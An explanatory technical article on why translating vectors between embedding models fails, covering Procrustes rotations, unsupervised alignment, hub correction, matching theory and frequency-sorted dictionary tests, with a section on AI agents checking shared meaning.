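# Why embedding translation fails on rare words, abstract concepts and mismatched training corpora

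## How vectors from one model are translated into another model's space

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model uses to represent a word or a text. Training places the vectors of items with similar meanings close together. All the vectors that one model produces, with the distances between them, form its embedding space. Two models trained separately end up with incompatible spaces, so the vector for "water" in one has no particular meaning in the other. Embedding translation is the attempt to map one space onto the other, so that a vector from the first model becomes the matching vector in the second.

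The technique began with dictionary induction, which uses known translations to find new ones. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) fitted a map from English vectors to Spanish ones on a list of known translations, then used it to translate words that were not on the list. Maps have since been used in search engines, where they let a newer model query millions of documents stored as an older model's vectors without recomputing those vectors. The maps work well for many words, but their mistakes usually involve words that were rare in a model's training text, words for abstract concepts, or pairs of models trained on different text.

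### Word vectors and text encoders

Word vectors are based on the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 proposal that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The lecture *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) still teaches J. R. Firth's version, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps".

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned the idea into a fast training procedure, which became the program word2vec. Its skip-gram version goes through a text word by word, using each word's vector to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. It then adjusts the vectors slightly to make the words that actually appear there more probable. Because "school" and "university" often appear near the same words, thousands of these small adjustments move their vectors closer together. Another version predicts the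 middle word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The later program fastText also uses the letter sequences inside a word.

Every word gets one vector this way, so "bank" has a single position that blends its riverside and financial meanings. The quality of a word's position depends on how often the word occurs in the training text. The position of a word that appears six times is based on at most 120 neighbouring words, compared with millions for a common word.

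A text encoder turns a whole sentence or passage into one vector. Developers usually start from a large pretrained network such as BERT or T5, called the backbone, and train it further so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Sentences about a river bank and a bank loan then get vectors in different parts of the space. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) points out that translation between text encoders lacks the closed vocabulary available for word vectors, where every word has a frequency and any two models have many words in common. There is no such list of the sentences a text encoder might receive, and two collections of text may have no sentence in common.

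### Why raw coordinates do not match

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch to how training scores a model. The score usually depends only on the distances between vectors, or on their dot products (the sum of the products of their matching numbers). Rotating the entire space changes none of these, so training doesn't favour one orientation over another. Two models can therefore have the same distances between vectors but different coordinates, like two maps of a town, one printed with north at the top and the other with east.

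Even models trained on exactly the same text can give every word the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates, according to *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014). *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) describes the same problem in comparing word use across historical periods. Similarities between words within one period were meaningful, but a word could be compared across periods only once the spaces had a common orientation.

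Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing two vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Applying the same rotation to both vectors doesn't change it.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared the fastText and word2vec vectors of about 20,000 English words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01, about what two random directions would give. They then replaced each vector with a list of the word's cosine similarities to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the same 300 in both models. The average cosine between a word's two lists was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other model was usually the same word. However, the two models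 shared only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours.

The distances between vectors in one model roughly match the distances between the corresponding vectors in the other. This similarity makes translation possible, but translation can fail because the match is only approximate.

### The Procrustes map

If two spaces differ mainly by a rotation, translating vectors between them means finding that rotation. The standard method requires seed pairs, which are items known to match across the two spaces, such as a word and its dictionary translation, or the same sentence run through two encoders.

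The seed vectors from model A form the columns of a matrix X, and their partners from model B form the columns of a matrix Y, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix W that minimises ||WX − Y||, the overall gap between the mapped vectors and their partners. W may rotate or mirror the space but not stretch it. Below, "rotation" covers both rotating and mirroring.

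A rotation preserves lengths, so minimising the squared gap between the mapped vectors and their partners is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between them. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. Applied to the product YXᵀ, it gives YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ. Removing the stretch Σ leaves W = UVᵀ, the rotation that maximises the sum.

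A toy example in two dimensions, with three seed pairs and a fourth word held out of the fit, shows the steps.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| water (seed) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| house (seed) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| money (seed) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| loan (held out) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Without translation, a comparison would match "house" in model A with "water" in model B, because the two words have exactly the same coordinates. The three seed pairs give a matrix YXᵀ with rows (0.48, −1.64) and (1.36, −0.48). Its singular value decomposition contains stretches of 2 and 1. Removing them leaves W, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise.

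W maps the held-out word "loan" from (−0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, −0.8). Its nearest neighbour is the correct one, model B's "loan", with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity with model B's "money" is 0.96.

Real seed pairs never agree this neatly. If three word vectors of equal length needed rotations of 84, 90 and 96 degrees, Procrustes would choose 90 and leave two of them slightly off. Using more pairs averages out more of this error. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves, for an idealised setting, that k pairs in general position determine the rotation in k dimensions. In practice people use many more pairs; Mikolov, Le and Sutskever used the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language. Maystre and colleagues tested seven recent text encoders and found that search across models failed almost completely without a map. It worked once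 they had fitted one, and stopped improving after roughly 10,000 sample texts. When two encoders produced vectors with different numbers of dimensions, the researchers padded the shorter vectors with zeros.

Maystre and colleagues also proved a limit on the error of the best rotation. If the dot products in the two spaces differ by δ on average (as a root mean square) and the vectors have D dimensions, the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ between a mapped vector and its partner. For vectors of length 1 with 768 dimensions and a δ of 0.01, that guarantees an average cosine of at least about 0.80. Their seven encoders did much better than this worst case. But the theorem limits only the average error over all items, which a thousand badly placed words among a hundred thousand would barely change.

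### How nearly the spaces match

Aligning two spaces with a rotation relies on approximate isomorphism, meaning that the spaces have nearly the same pattern of distances. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) strictly tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They drew graphs linking each word to its nearest neighbours, one for the ten most frequent English nouns and one for their German translations. The two graphs did not match, even though both sets of vectors were trained on Wikipedia text with the same settings. When they compared ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, the graphs matched for one sample.

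That test is strict, since a single changed link is enough to fail it. A rotation fitted between the same two languages still correctly translates about four in five test words, which suggests that the match is loose everywhere but often good enough for common words.

Results from 2026 differ on how well a rotation translates vectors between current models. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that one rotation almost perfectly aligns the image vectors of separately trained image-and-text models, and that the rotation fitted on images also improves the match between their text vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested steering, in which a vector carried over from one model shifts the behaviour of another. A rotation kept 81–92% of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map across language models and several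 vision models. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), by contrast, a rotation between two independently trained encoders of satellite data matched only 7% of cases correctly in one direction and 11% in the other. Chance was 0.25%, so the spaces shared some structure, but a general linear map matched 28–32%.

A rotation sometimes works better than a general linear map. A general linear map can stretch and flatten the space to fit the seed pairs, which can destroy distinctions that were correct in the first model's space. In search tests by Maystre and colleagues, the rotation consistently beat the general linear map when the stronger model supplied the queries.

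### Fitting the map without seed pairs

Sometimes there are no seed pairs, as with two languages that lack a shared dictionary, or a leaked database of vectors from an unknown model. Unsupervised translation then fits the map using only the shapes of the two spaces. The best-known procedure comes from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017), which used 300-dimensional fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in each language. The procedure has four steps.

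1. **Adversarial mapping.** A small neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell mapped source vectors from genuine target vectors. Training adjusts W at the same time to make the two sets indistinguishable, while keeping W close to a rotation. The result is a rough alignment.
2. **A provisional dictionary.** The rough map proposes a match for each of the most frequent words. The procedure keeps a pair only if each word is the other's nearest neighbour.
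3. **Procrustes refinement.** These pairs serve as seed pairs, and the formula above gives a better W.
4. **Lookup.** To translate any word, map its vector and take the nearest neighbour in the target space, with a correction for vectors that crowd in as everyone's neighbour.

The team also tried a simpler first step than the adversarial one, matching only the overall spread and correlations of the two clouds of vectors, but it failed. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* gives a reason: once the vectors are standardised to equal spread in every direction, every rotation of the cloud has the same averages and correlations, so these statistics cannot identify the right rotation. Finding it requires information about the finer shape of the cloud.

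In a test with 1,500 English words and 200,000 candidate translations, the full procedure, which uses no seed pairs, ranked the correct Spanish word first for 81.7% of the words. A Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 seed words reached 81.4%. For Russian, the figures were 44.0% without seed pairs and 51.7% with them, and for Chinese they were 32.5% and 42.7%. These results are from 2017, but the approach is still in use. Newer methods for text encoders, such as vec2vec, serve the same purpose, and Dar uses Procrustes with clusters of similar sentences as landmarks instead of frequent words.

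The 2017 procedure relies mainly on frequent words throughout. The fastText training ignored words that occurred fewer than five times, and the experiments kept only the 200,000 most frequent of the rest. The discriminator received only the top 50,000, because including rarer words made the result slightly worse. The provisional dictionary used the most frequent words. The best run was chosen solely by how well the 10,000 most frequent source words were matched with target words.

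Conneau and colleagues left rare words out of the fit because they get fewer updates in training and are more likely to appear in different contexts in each body of text, "which makes them harder to align". Leaving them out improves the map, but it also makes the translation of a rare word an extrapolation. The rotation is fitted to common words and then applied to the rare word, without any check during fitting on where the rare word ends up.

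An unsupervised method can also fail to find a map that exists, which is a matching failure. Søgaard and colleagues ran the procedure from English to Estonian and got 0% of test words right. They then used words spelled identically in both languages as seed pairs and got 31%. These pairs form a crude dictionary, but nobody has to compile it by hand. For Finnish, the result rose from 0.09% to 28%. Two models of the same language can largely avoid this failure, because almost every word in one vocabulary can form a seed pair with itself in the other.

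### Two ways to score a map

Top-1 accuracy, also called precision at 1, is the share of test items whose correct match is the nearest neighbour after mapping. The other common score is the average cosine similarity between mapped vectors and their correct matches. The same mapping can score high on one and low on the other.

If "loan" had appeared only a few times in model B's training corpus, its vector in the toy example might sit at (−0.28, −0.96), some 14 degrees from its earlier place. The map is unchanged and still sends model A's "loan" to (−0.6, −0.8). The cosine with the correct partner is still high, at 0.94, but the cosine with "money" is 0.96, so "loan" is matched to "money". Over all four words, the average cosine is 0.98 and top-1 accuracy is three out of four, but the three successes are the seed words, and accuracy is zero on "loan", the only word that tested the map.

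A real space holds hundreds of thousands of candidate words instead of three, and published results show the effect. Mikolov and colleagues used the cosine between a mapped English word and its nearest Spanish neighbour as a measure of confidence. Without a threshold, top-1 accuracy was 53% on words just outside the 5,000 most frequent. When they accepted only cosines of at least 0.7, the method translated 17% of the words, and 78% of those translations were correct. The other 22% were scored as wrong despite their high confidence, though the true error rate must be lower because the scoring counted synonyms as errors.

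In *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, Yang and Eshraghian (2025) translated internal vectors from Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B. They reported an average cosine of 0.538 over five prompts on different topics, compared with an expected 0.1 for random vectors, which is a low bar. The cosine for the prompt on photosynthesis was 0.393, and the results don't show whether the translated vector was closer to photosynthesis than to another topic in biology. Average cosine is useful for choosing between two runs of one method, as Conneau and colleagues used it, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular word was translated correctly.

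### Two agents and a clause

These scores also matter when AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, have to agree on something. Agents on different models need a learned map between their spaces, whereas agents on the same model already share one, according to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026). In experiments reported in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), pairs of agents built on different Qwen3 models did better by sharing aligned internal states than by sending text, at least on familiar tasks where both had seen the same input.

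According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), the protocols that agents use today standardise the format of a message but don't ensure that both sides take "New York" to mean the same place. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example, in which one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first means any cause for concern, the second flags only severe ones, and both believe they are applying the same policy.

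Schoenegger and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't use vectors. They ask both agents whether a term applies to the same recorded events, and certify the term if the agents contradict each other rarely enough. With the settings used in their simulations (at most 5% disagreement, at 95% confidence), a term needs 52 usable comparisons with no contradictions to pass. A term with only a dozen usable comparisons cannot pass, however well the agents agree, and Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that rarely used terms may fail for this reason alone.

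Comparing vectors seems to be an easier way for two agents to confirm that they mean the same thing by a clause. One agent embeds the clause, a map translates the vector into the other agent's space, and the other agent checks whether the result matches its own vector for the same words. Because both agents can embed any text, they can easily produce seed pairs, and the pairs need not be mismatched. But the map would still be based mainly on common language, and a translated vector could have a high cosine similarity to the correct vector and still be closer to a wrong one. Which words in the clause would such a map get wrong?

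## Why theory predicts errors on rare words and mismatched corpora

A map can send a word to the wrong neighbour for three reasons. The first is sampling noise, which is error in a word's vector because the word appeared few times in the training text. If "escrow" appeared six times, six other contexts would have given it a different vector. The second is difference in use, where two bodies of text use a word differently. "Cell" has different neighbours in biology papers and phone reviews, and training on more of either would not change that. The third is matching failure, which happens only in unsupervised translation, for example between English and Estonian.

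Experiments often mix these causes, but each should respond differently to extra data.

| Cause | More text of the same kind | More seed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Errors fall | Little change once the rotation is accurate |
| Difference in use | Errors remain | Little change |
| Matching failure | Little change | A modest number of pairs removes it |

Seed pairs improve the rotation, which is the same for the whole vocabulary, but they don't move individual word vectors. Even adding "escrow" to a list of 5,000 seed pairs would barely change the rotation.

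Søgaard and colleagues tested whether matching failed on Finnish because the Finnish Wikipedia, at 12 million words, was too small. They replaced it with a web corpus of 1.7 billion words and still got 0% of test words right. When they changed only the random starting values, about one run in ten from English to Estonian, Finnish or Greek did as well as the runs to Turkish, which got about a third of test words right.

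Sampling noise is harder to distinguish from a difference in use when a word is rare. If all six occurrences of "escrow" come from one article about house sales, its vector will look like one trained on a corpus where the word appears only in discussions of house sales, and only more text can distinguish the two cases.

### How noise becomes a wrong translation

Let t be the position of the correct target vector, and suppose the map sends the source word to t plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. If a rival word lies at distance δ from t, the mapped vector ends up closer to the rival only when the noise moves it more than δ/2 in the rival's direction. Movement at right angles to that direction makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to both squared distances. The mapped vector is therefore closer to the rival with probability Φ(−δ/(2σ)),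 where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The error of an average of n independent observations is proportional to 1/√n. If a word's vector behaves like an average over its n occurrences, then σ = s/√n, where s is the noise from a single occurrence, so rarer words have a larger σ. The table uses the illustrative values δ = 1 and s = 5, which don't come from measurements of any model.

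| Occurrences | σ | A single rival wins | At least one of ten rivals wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 16% | 82% |
| 25 | 1 | 31% | 98% |

The last column assumes ten rivals at the same distance from the target, with independent chances of beating it. Their chances are independent if their directions from the target are at right angles to one another, which is easily possible in 300 dimensions. If all ten lay in the same direction, the error at 100 occurrences would stay at 16%. Real near-synonyms probably fall between these two cases.

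The distance to the rival matters as much as the number of occurrences. With δ = 5 instead of 1, a word seen 25 times loses to a given rival only 0.6% of the time. This fits with *Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019), which found that a word's vector usually reveals broad classes of meaning, such as "person" or "location", once a meaning has occurred more than about 20 times. A vector can therefore be good enough to place "escrow" among financial terms and still be too noisy to separate it from "deposit".

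The square-root law is the weakest of the assumptions, because occurrences within one document aren't independent and training is more complicated than averaging. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested language models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The models had to prefer a sentence that used a rare word correctly over one with the wrong word swapped in. Scores rose with every step up in word frequency, as the noise account predicts. But the models trained on more text also did better on words with the same number of occurrences. So s is not a constant, presumably because each occurrence is more informative when the model already has good vectors for the surrounding words.

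Noise in the target model's vector causes more errors than noise in the vector being translated, the case considered so far. Suppose "loan" is common in model A but rare in model B, so that the map sends A's vector exactly to t, while B's own vector for "loan" is t plus noise. Noise in every direction now counts, because it all adds to the distance between B's vector and t, which is about σ√d in d dimensions. With 300 dimensions and the same illustrative values, the vector for a word with fewer than 7,500 occurrences is further from t than that of a common word one unit away, so the translation is almost always the common word instead. For a word that is rare in only one of the models, translation into that model should be much less reliable than translation out of it.

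### When more text makes the error certain

If a word is used differently in the two corpora, its mapped vector shifts by a fixed amount in addition to the noise. If the shift moves the vector a distance u towards the rival, the probability of choosing the rival is Φ((u − δ/2)/σ). More text reduces this probability towards zero when u is less than δ/2, but raises it towards one when u is greater. With u = 0.6 and the values above, the probability is 54% at 25 occurrences, 58% at 100 and 98% at 10,000.

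A dictionary test would score all of these as mistakes, though the map may correctly reflect how the texts use the words. If one corpus uses "cell" almost only for phones, its vector for "cell" arguably should be closer to the other corpus's "handset" than to the other corpus's "cell". A mismatch like this would be the useful result for two agents comparing a clause, if they could distinguish it from noise.

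The distance δ also depends on the corpus. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) points out that a lawyer sees "felony" and "misdemeanor" as different charges with different consequences, while someone with another background may judge their similarity quite differently. A model trained on text that hardly distinguishes the two words would place them so close together that a little noise is enough to swap them.

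### Training the same model twice

Training the same model several times reveals noise in its word vectors. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec ten times on one newspaper corpus with different random starting values and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours across the runs. Rare words kept the fewest neighbours and frequent words the most. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times were often unstable. Among three models trained on arts articles from the *New York Times*, any two shared on average only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international".

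Reruns on identical text miss part of the noise, because each word's contexts stay the same. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a thesis on stability, therefore used three designs, with at least 128 runs of each. One kept the documents in a fixed order, another shuffled them, and the third drew documents at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Only the third imitates sampling noise. With shuffling alone, scores on a standard analogy test ranged from 39% to 47% for Finnish, but only from 73.7% to 74.8% for English, which had about 29 times as much text.

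The thesis also shows that a small change in cosine similarity can move a word several places in a ranking. In one run of word2vec on the English Wikipedia, "relativistic" was the tenth nearest neighbour of "momentum", with a cosine of 0.572. In another run it was sixteenth, with a cosine of 0.564. Many words are at nearly the same distance, so tiny changes reorder them, and top-1 accuracy depends entirely on which word ranks first.

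Wendlandt and colleagues nevertheless concluded that frequency is "not a major factor in stability". Their regression predicted a word's stability from its properties, the training text and the algorithm. It explained about 30% of the variation with or without frequency, and frequency alone explained under 1%. Part of speech, and whether both corpora came from the same field, mattered more.

This is weaker evidence about rare words than it sounds. The regression covered only the 2,521 words that appeared in all seven of its corpora, which excludes the rarest words. Many of its comparisons were between different corpora or algorithms, which adds a lot of variation unrelated to frequency. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) argues that most of the regression's other factors are themselves related to frequency, because some parts of speech are more common than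 others and a larger corpus contains each word more often.

One of their findings holds despite these objections. Words of medium frequency varied enormously in stability, which a single value of s can't explain, so some words must be noisier per occurrence than others. Numerals, for instance, kept 47% of their neighbours on average, compared with 30% for nouns. A word that appears in many unrelated contexts should have a large s, which may be one reason to expect errors on abstract words even when they are common.

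### Rare words in a region of their own

The vectors of rare words are noisy, and they are also biased away from their proper positions. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News and the word vectors inside a translation model, counting the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as popular and the rest as rare. Popular words had sensible neighbours, but more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and usually had nothing to do with the word's meaning. The neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away.

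Gong and colleagues attribute this to how often each word's vector is updated. All vectors start near the origin, and training moves a word's vector only when the word appears. Over a full training run, a common word's vector moved about twice as far as a rare word's. Rare words' vectors therefore stay near the origin, close to others that have hardly moved.

This can cause errors in a map fitted on frequent words when a word is common in one training corpus and rare in the other. If the word is common in model A's corpus, its vector lies among the common words, so the map sends it to the region of common words in model B, but model B's vector for the word is elsewhere. The nearest neighbour will be some common word, and this can happen even if both corpora use the word in the same way. Scaling all vectors to the same length doesn't fix this, since Gong and colleagues measured neighbours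 by cosine similarity, which ignores length. If both models keep the same rare words near the origin, a rotation will carry one group onto the other, because rotations preserve distance from the origin.

Models can also differ in where they place rare words. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that multilingual BERT places rare words near the origin and frequent ones far from it. Earlier work on the English version had found the reverse, and no rotation can turn one arrangement into the other.

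Frequency effects extend beyond word2vec and its relatives to models like these two, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* reports that, in such models, a rare word's vectors vary less from sentence to sentence than a common word's, which distorts the rare word's measured similarity to other words.

This bias affects many rare words in the same way, unlike random noise, so seed pairs could reveal it only if some of them come from rare words, no matter how many pairs there are.

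### Hubs and the CSLS correction

Some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of far too many others. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, because distances there are nearly equal and a vector slightly closer than average to the middle of the cloud of vectors is slightly closer to almost everything. A precise query vector is still nearest to its correct translation, but noise removes most of that translation's advantage over other candidates, so a hub is likely to be nearest instead.

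The usual correction is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, which Conneau and colleagues used in their 2017 procedure. For a mapped source vector x and a candidate target vector y, the score is

CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r_T(x) − r_S(y)

Here r_T(x) is the average cosine between x and its K nearest target vectors, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between y and its K nearest mapped source vectors. K is usually 10. A hub is close to many mapped vectors, so its r_S is high and its score drops.

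Suppose a mapped word has a cosine of 0.70 with its correct partner and 0.72 with a hub, and its r_T is 0.60. Plain cosine ranks the hub first. If r_S is 0.55 for the partner and 0.68 for the hub, the CSLS scores are 0.25 and 0.16, so the partner ranks first. The r_T term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking for a given word. It does matter when the method compares scores across words, for example to decide which pairs to trust.

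CSLS beat plain cosine similarity in all the experiments by Søgaard and colleagues, but it changes only the ranking of candidates. If noise has moved a rare word's vector into another topic, the correct translation isn't among the close candidates, and CSLS's penalty on hubs won't put it there.

### How much noise matching can survive

Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of unsupervised translation called geometric planted matching. It starts with n random points in d dimensions, with a spread of 1 in each coordinate, and a shuffled copy with noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. The task is to match each point to its copy. In *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) proved that when d is much larger than log n, the best overall assignment makes no mistakes if σ² is below d/(4 log n). They conjectured that above this level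 it would mismatch a substantial share of the points, but later work found that it still matches almost all of them correctly until σ² reaches d/(2 log n).

This second limit arises because noise gives some wrong candidates high scores by chance. A point's dot product with its true partner is about d larger than with a random other point, while the highest score that noise produces among n candidates is about σ√(2d log n). The true partner stops standing out when these two amounts are equal, at σ² = d/(2 log n).

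Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions*, proved that almost every pair can be recovered when the noise is slightly below the limit, but that slightly above it no method can recover any fixed fraction of them, however small. Over a range of noise levels where two noisy copies of the same points are useless, adding a third allows nearly complete recovery, so a third model could in principle help to match two others.

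For 200,000 words in 300 dimensions, the limit on σ is about 3.5, so the noise could be several times larger than the spread of the points. That limit looks far too high for real vocabularies because random points, unlike real words, have no near-synonyms. Two random points are about 24 units apart, and hardly any pair is much closer. For two words only 5 units apart, the formula for a single rival gives a 24% chance of confusion at the same noise level.

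The theorem also assumes equal noise for every point. If noise depends on word frequency, common words could be well inside the limit and rare words well outside it. The map would then work almost perfectly on common words and fail on rare ones, though the proof doesn't cover this mixed case. *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model* (2024) extends some of the theory to points that aren't normally distributed and to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

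These results assume that both clouds share the same coordinates. In embedding translation, the two spaces also differ by an unknown rotation, so an unsupervised method can compare only distances or dot products within each space. *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this restriction loses almost nothing when the dimension d is much smaller than log n, because the noise limits are the same with and without shared coordinates. Embeddings don't meet that condition, since they have hundreds of dimensions and log n is about 12 for 200,000 words.

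*High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (Niu, Schramm and Xu, 2026) gives a method for many dimensions that provably recovers every pair in reasonable time. Aligning word embeddings across languages is one of its motivating examples. The method needs ρ² above about 0.58, where ρ is the correlation between matching points after the correct rotation. If the rotation is known, the limit for 200,000 words in 300 dimensions is a ρ² of about 0.075. Niu and colleagues also proved that correlations much lower than this method needs are enough even when the rotation is unknown, if computing time doesn't matter.

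In *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) removed the lower limit on correlation. Their method works for any fixed correlation, even when the only data are which pairs of points are more similar than some threshold. But it tries every possible choice of a small number K of seed pairs, which takes roughly n^(K+2) steps for n points. K has to exceed 1/r⁴, where r is the correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no similarities. At r = 0.5, that means at least 17 seed pairs and n¹⁹ steps, or about 10¹⁰⁰ for a vocabulary of 200,000 words. If the 17 pairs are known in advance, the exponent drops from 19 to about 3.

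That difference explains matching failure well. The two spaces may contain enough information to determine the map, but finding it without any seed pairs can take an infeasible amount of computation. A handful of correct pairs removes most of that computation, but seed pairs can't fix the translation of a word whose own vector is mostly noise.

### Whether the spaces share a geometry at all

All of this theory assumes that two embedding spaces differ by a rotation plus noise. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on a common representation as they become more capable, which would make the assumption more accurate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the models are supposed to converge to.

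In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) showed that the convergence can be exact in deep linear networks, simplified models whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and most give different geometries. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, tends towards solutions with small gradients. Ziyin and Chuang proved that this tendency leads networks of different width and depth to the same geometry, up to rotation and scale, even if each network is trained on a differently transformed version of the inputs.

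Ziyin and Chuang also list six ways to break the result. One is weight decay, which developers routinely use to penalize large weights. Another resembles training on mismatched corpora. If one network's data contain features that the other's lack, and the correct outputs depend on those features, the representations no longer match. They cite a value of around 0.2 for real models on a common scale where 1 means identical geometry, so real models are far from the perfect case.

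In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed simple learners trained to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. When two learners were trained on different versions of this objective, their distances between items came to follow the same order but differed in size. Each item would then have the same nearest neighbours in both spaces, but no rotation would align the spaces exactly, even with unlimited text. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in the simple learners, but several of these predictions failed in real trained networks.

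Their analysis also bears on vocabulary size. A word is certain to keep its k nearest neighbours in another model if the gap between its distances to its kth and (k+1)th neighbours is more than twice the largest change in any of its distances. This is a worst-case version of the midpoint rule for a single rival. Adding candidate words narrows these gaps, so the same small disagreement between models changes more neighbours. Errors should therefore increase with the number of candidates and be most frequent where many words have similar meanings.

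## Dictionary tests sorted by word frequency

Dictionary induction can show directly whether maps do worse on rare words. Researchers translate thousands of words, sort them by frequency and count the correct translations in each band. Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) did this in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* with fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in five Slavic languages (Polish, Czech, Russian, Slovak and Ukrainian) and five Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Catalan).

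They first had to build dictionaries, because existing ones left out most inflected forms. A test list might contain the Spanish *hablar* ("to speak") but not *hablaremos* ("we will speak"), and in these languages many rare words are rare forms of common ones. The team combined synonym databases with inflection tables to make 40 dictionaries, one for each direction of 20 language pairs. The largest collection, for French and Italian, had 705,800 word pairs, and the smallest, for Slovak and Ukrainian, had 3,434. Choosing related languages made it clearer which translation was correct. The English "talked" corresponds to many Spanish forms, but the Portuguese *falavam* ("they were talking") arguably has one best translation, *hablaban*.

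The team tested three mapping methods, each of which fits a rotation to known translations. Two of them then repeatedly refit the map on word pairs generated with it. Running four kinds of test for each method and dictionary gave 480 experiments. All three methods showed the same trends, so the results below are only for the best one, which Ruder, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*. The researchers fitted each map on the 200,000 most frequent words of each language, but in the tests the correct translation competed with every other word in the target vocabulary.

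The dictionary tests covered nine bands of words, grouped by frequency rank. From Catalan to Portuguese, top-1 accuracy fell from 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words to 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. The other language pairs showed a similar drop, even though conditions were favourable. Most pairs were closely related languages, and all the vectors came from Wikipedia. fastText also uses letter sequences, so the frequent *hablar* can help determine the vector for the rare *hablaremos*.

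Sampling noise would produce a fall like this, but the rare bands also contain more future tenses and imperatives, which might be hard to translate for other reasons. The test also sorted words only by their frequency in the source language, so it can't separate noise in the source vector from noise in the target vector, which should cause more errors.

### Rare words and rare forms of common words

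A lexeme is a word together with all its inflected forms. A word can be rare because its whole lexeme is rare, like "escrow", or because it is a rare form of a common lexeme, like *hablaremos*. To separate these two causes, Czarnowska and colleagues first compared grammatical forms. The table gives some of their French-to-Spanish results. The accuracy figures leave out forms that never appeared in Wikipedia.

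| Form of the French word | Top-1 accuracy | Share among the 10,000 most frequent words | Share never seen in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, masculine singular | 62.7% | 29% | 2% |
| Noun, singular | 56.7% | 45% | 2% |
| Noun, plural | 53.6% | 31% | 4% |
| Verb, infinitive | 50.6% | 35% | 2% |
| Verb, "she would speak" | 41.0% | 0% | 23% |
| Verb, "they will speak" | 34.7% | 0% | 27% |
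| Verb, "speak!" (plural) | 1.5% | 3% | 25% |

Forms that are usually rare did worse, but rarity alone can't explain the 1.5% for plural imperatives. French spells most of them the same way as the present tense, so *parlez* means both "speak!" and "you speak". Spanish uses *hablad* for the command and *habláis* for the present tense. Wikipedia contains few commands, so the single vector for *parlez* probably reflects the present tense, and a map that sends it to *habláis* is marked wrong when the dictionary lists *hablad*. Czarnowska and colleagues suspect that shared spellings harm the vectors, and more text of the same kind would not correct this.

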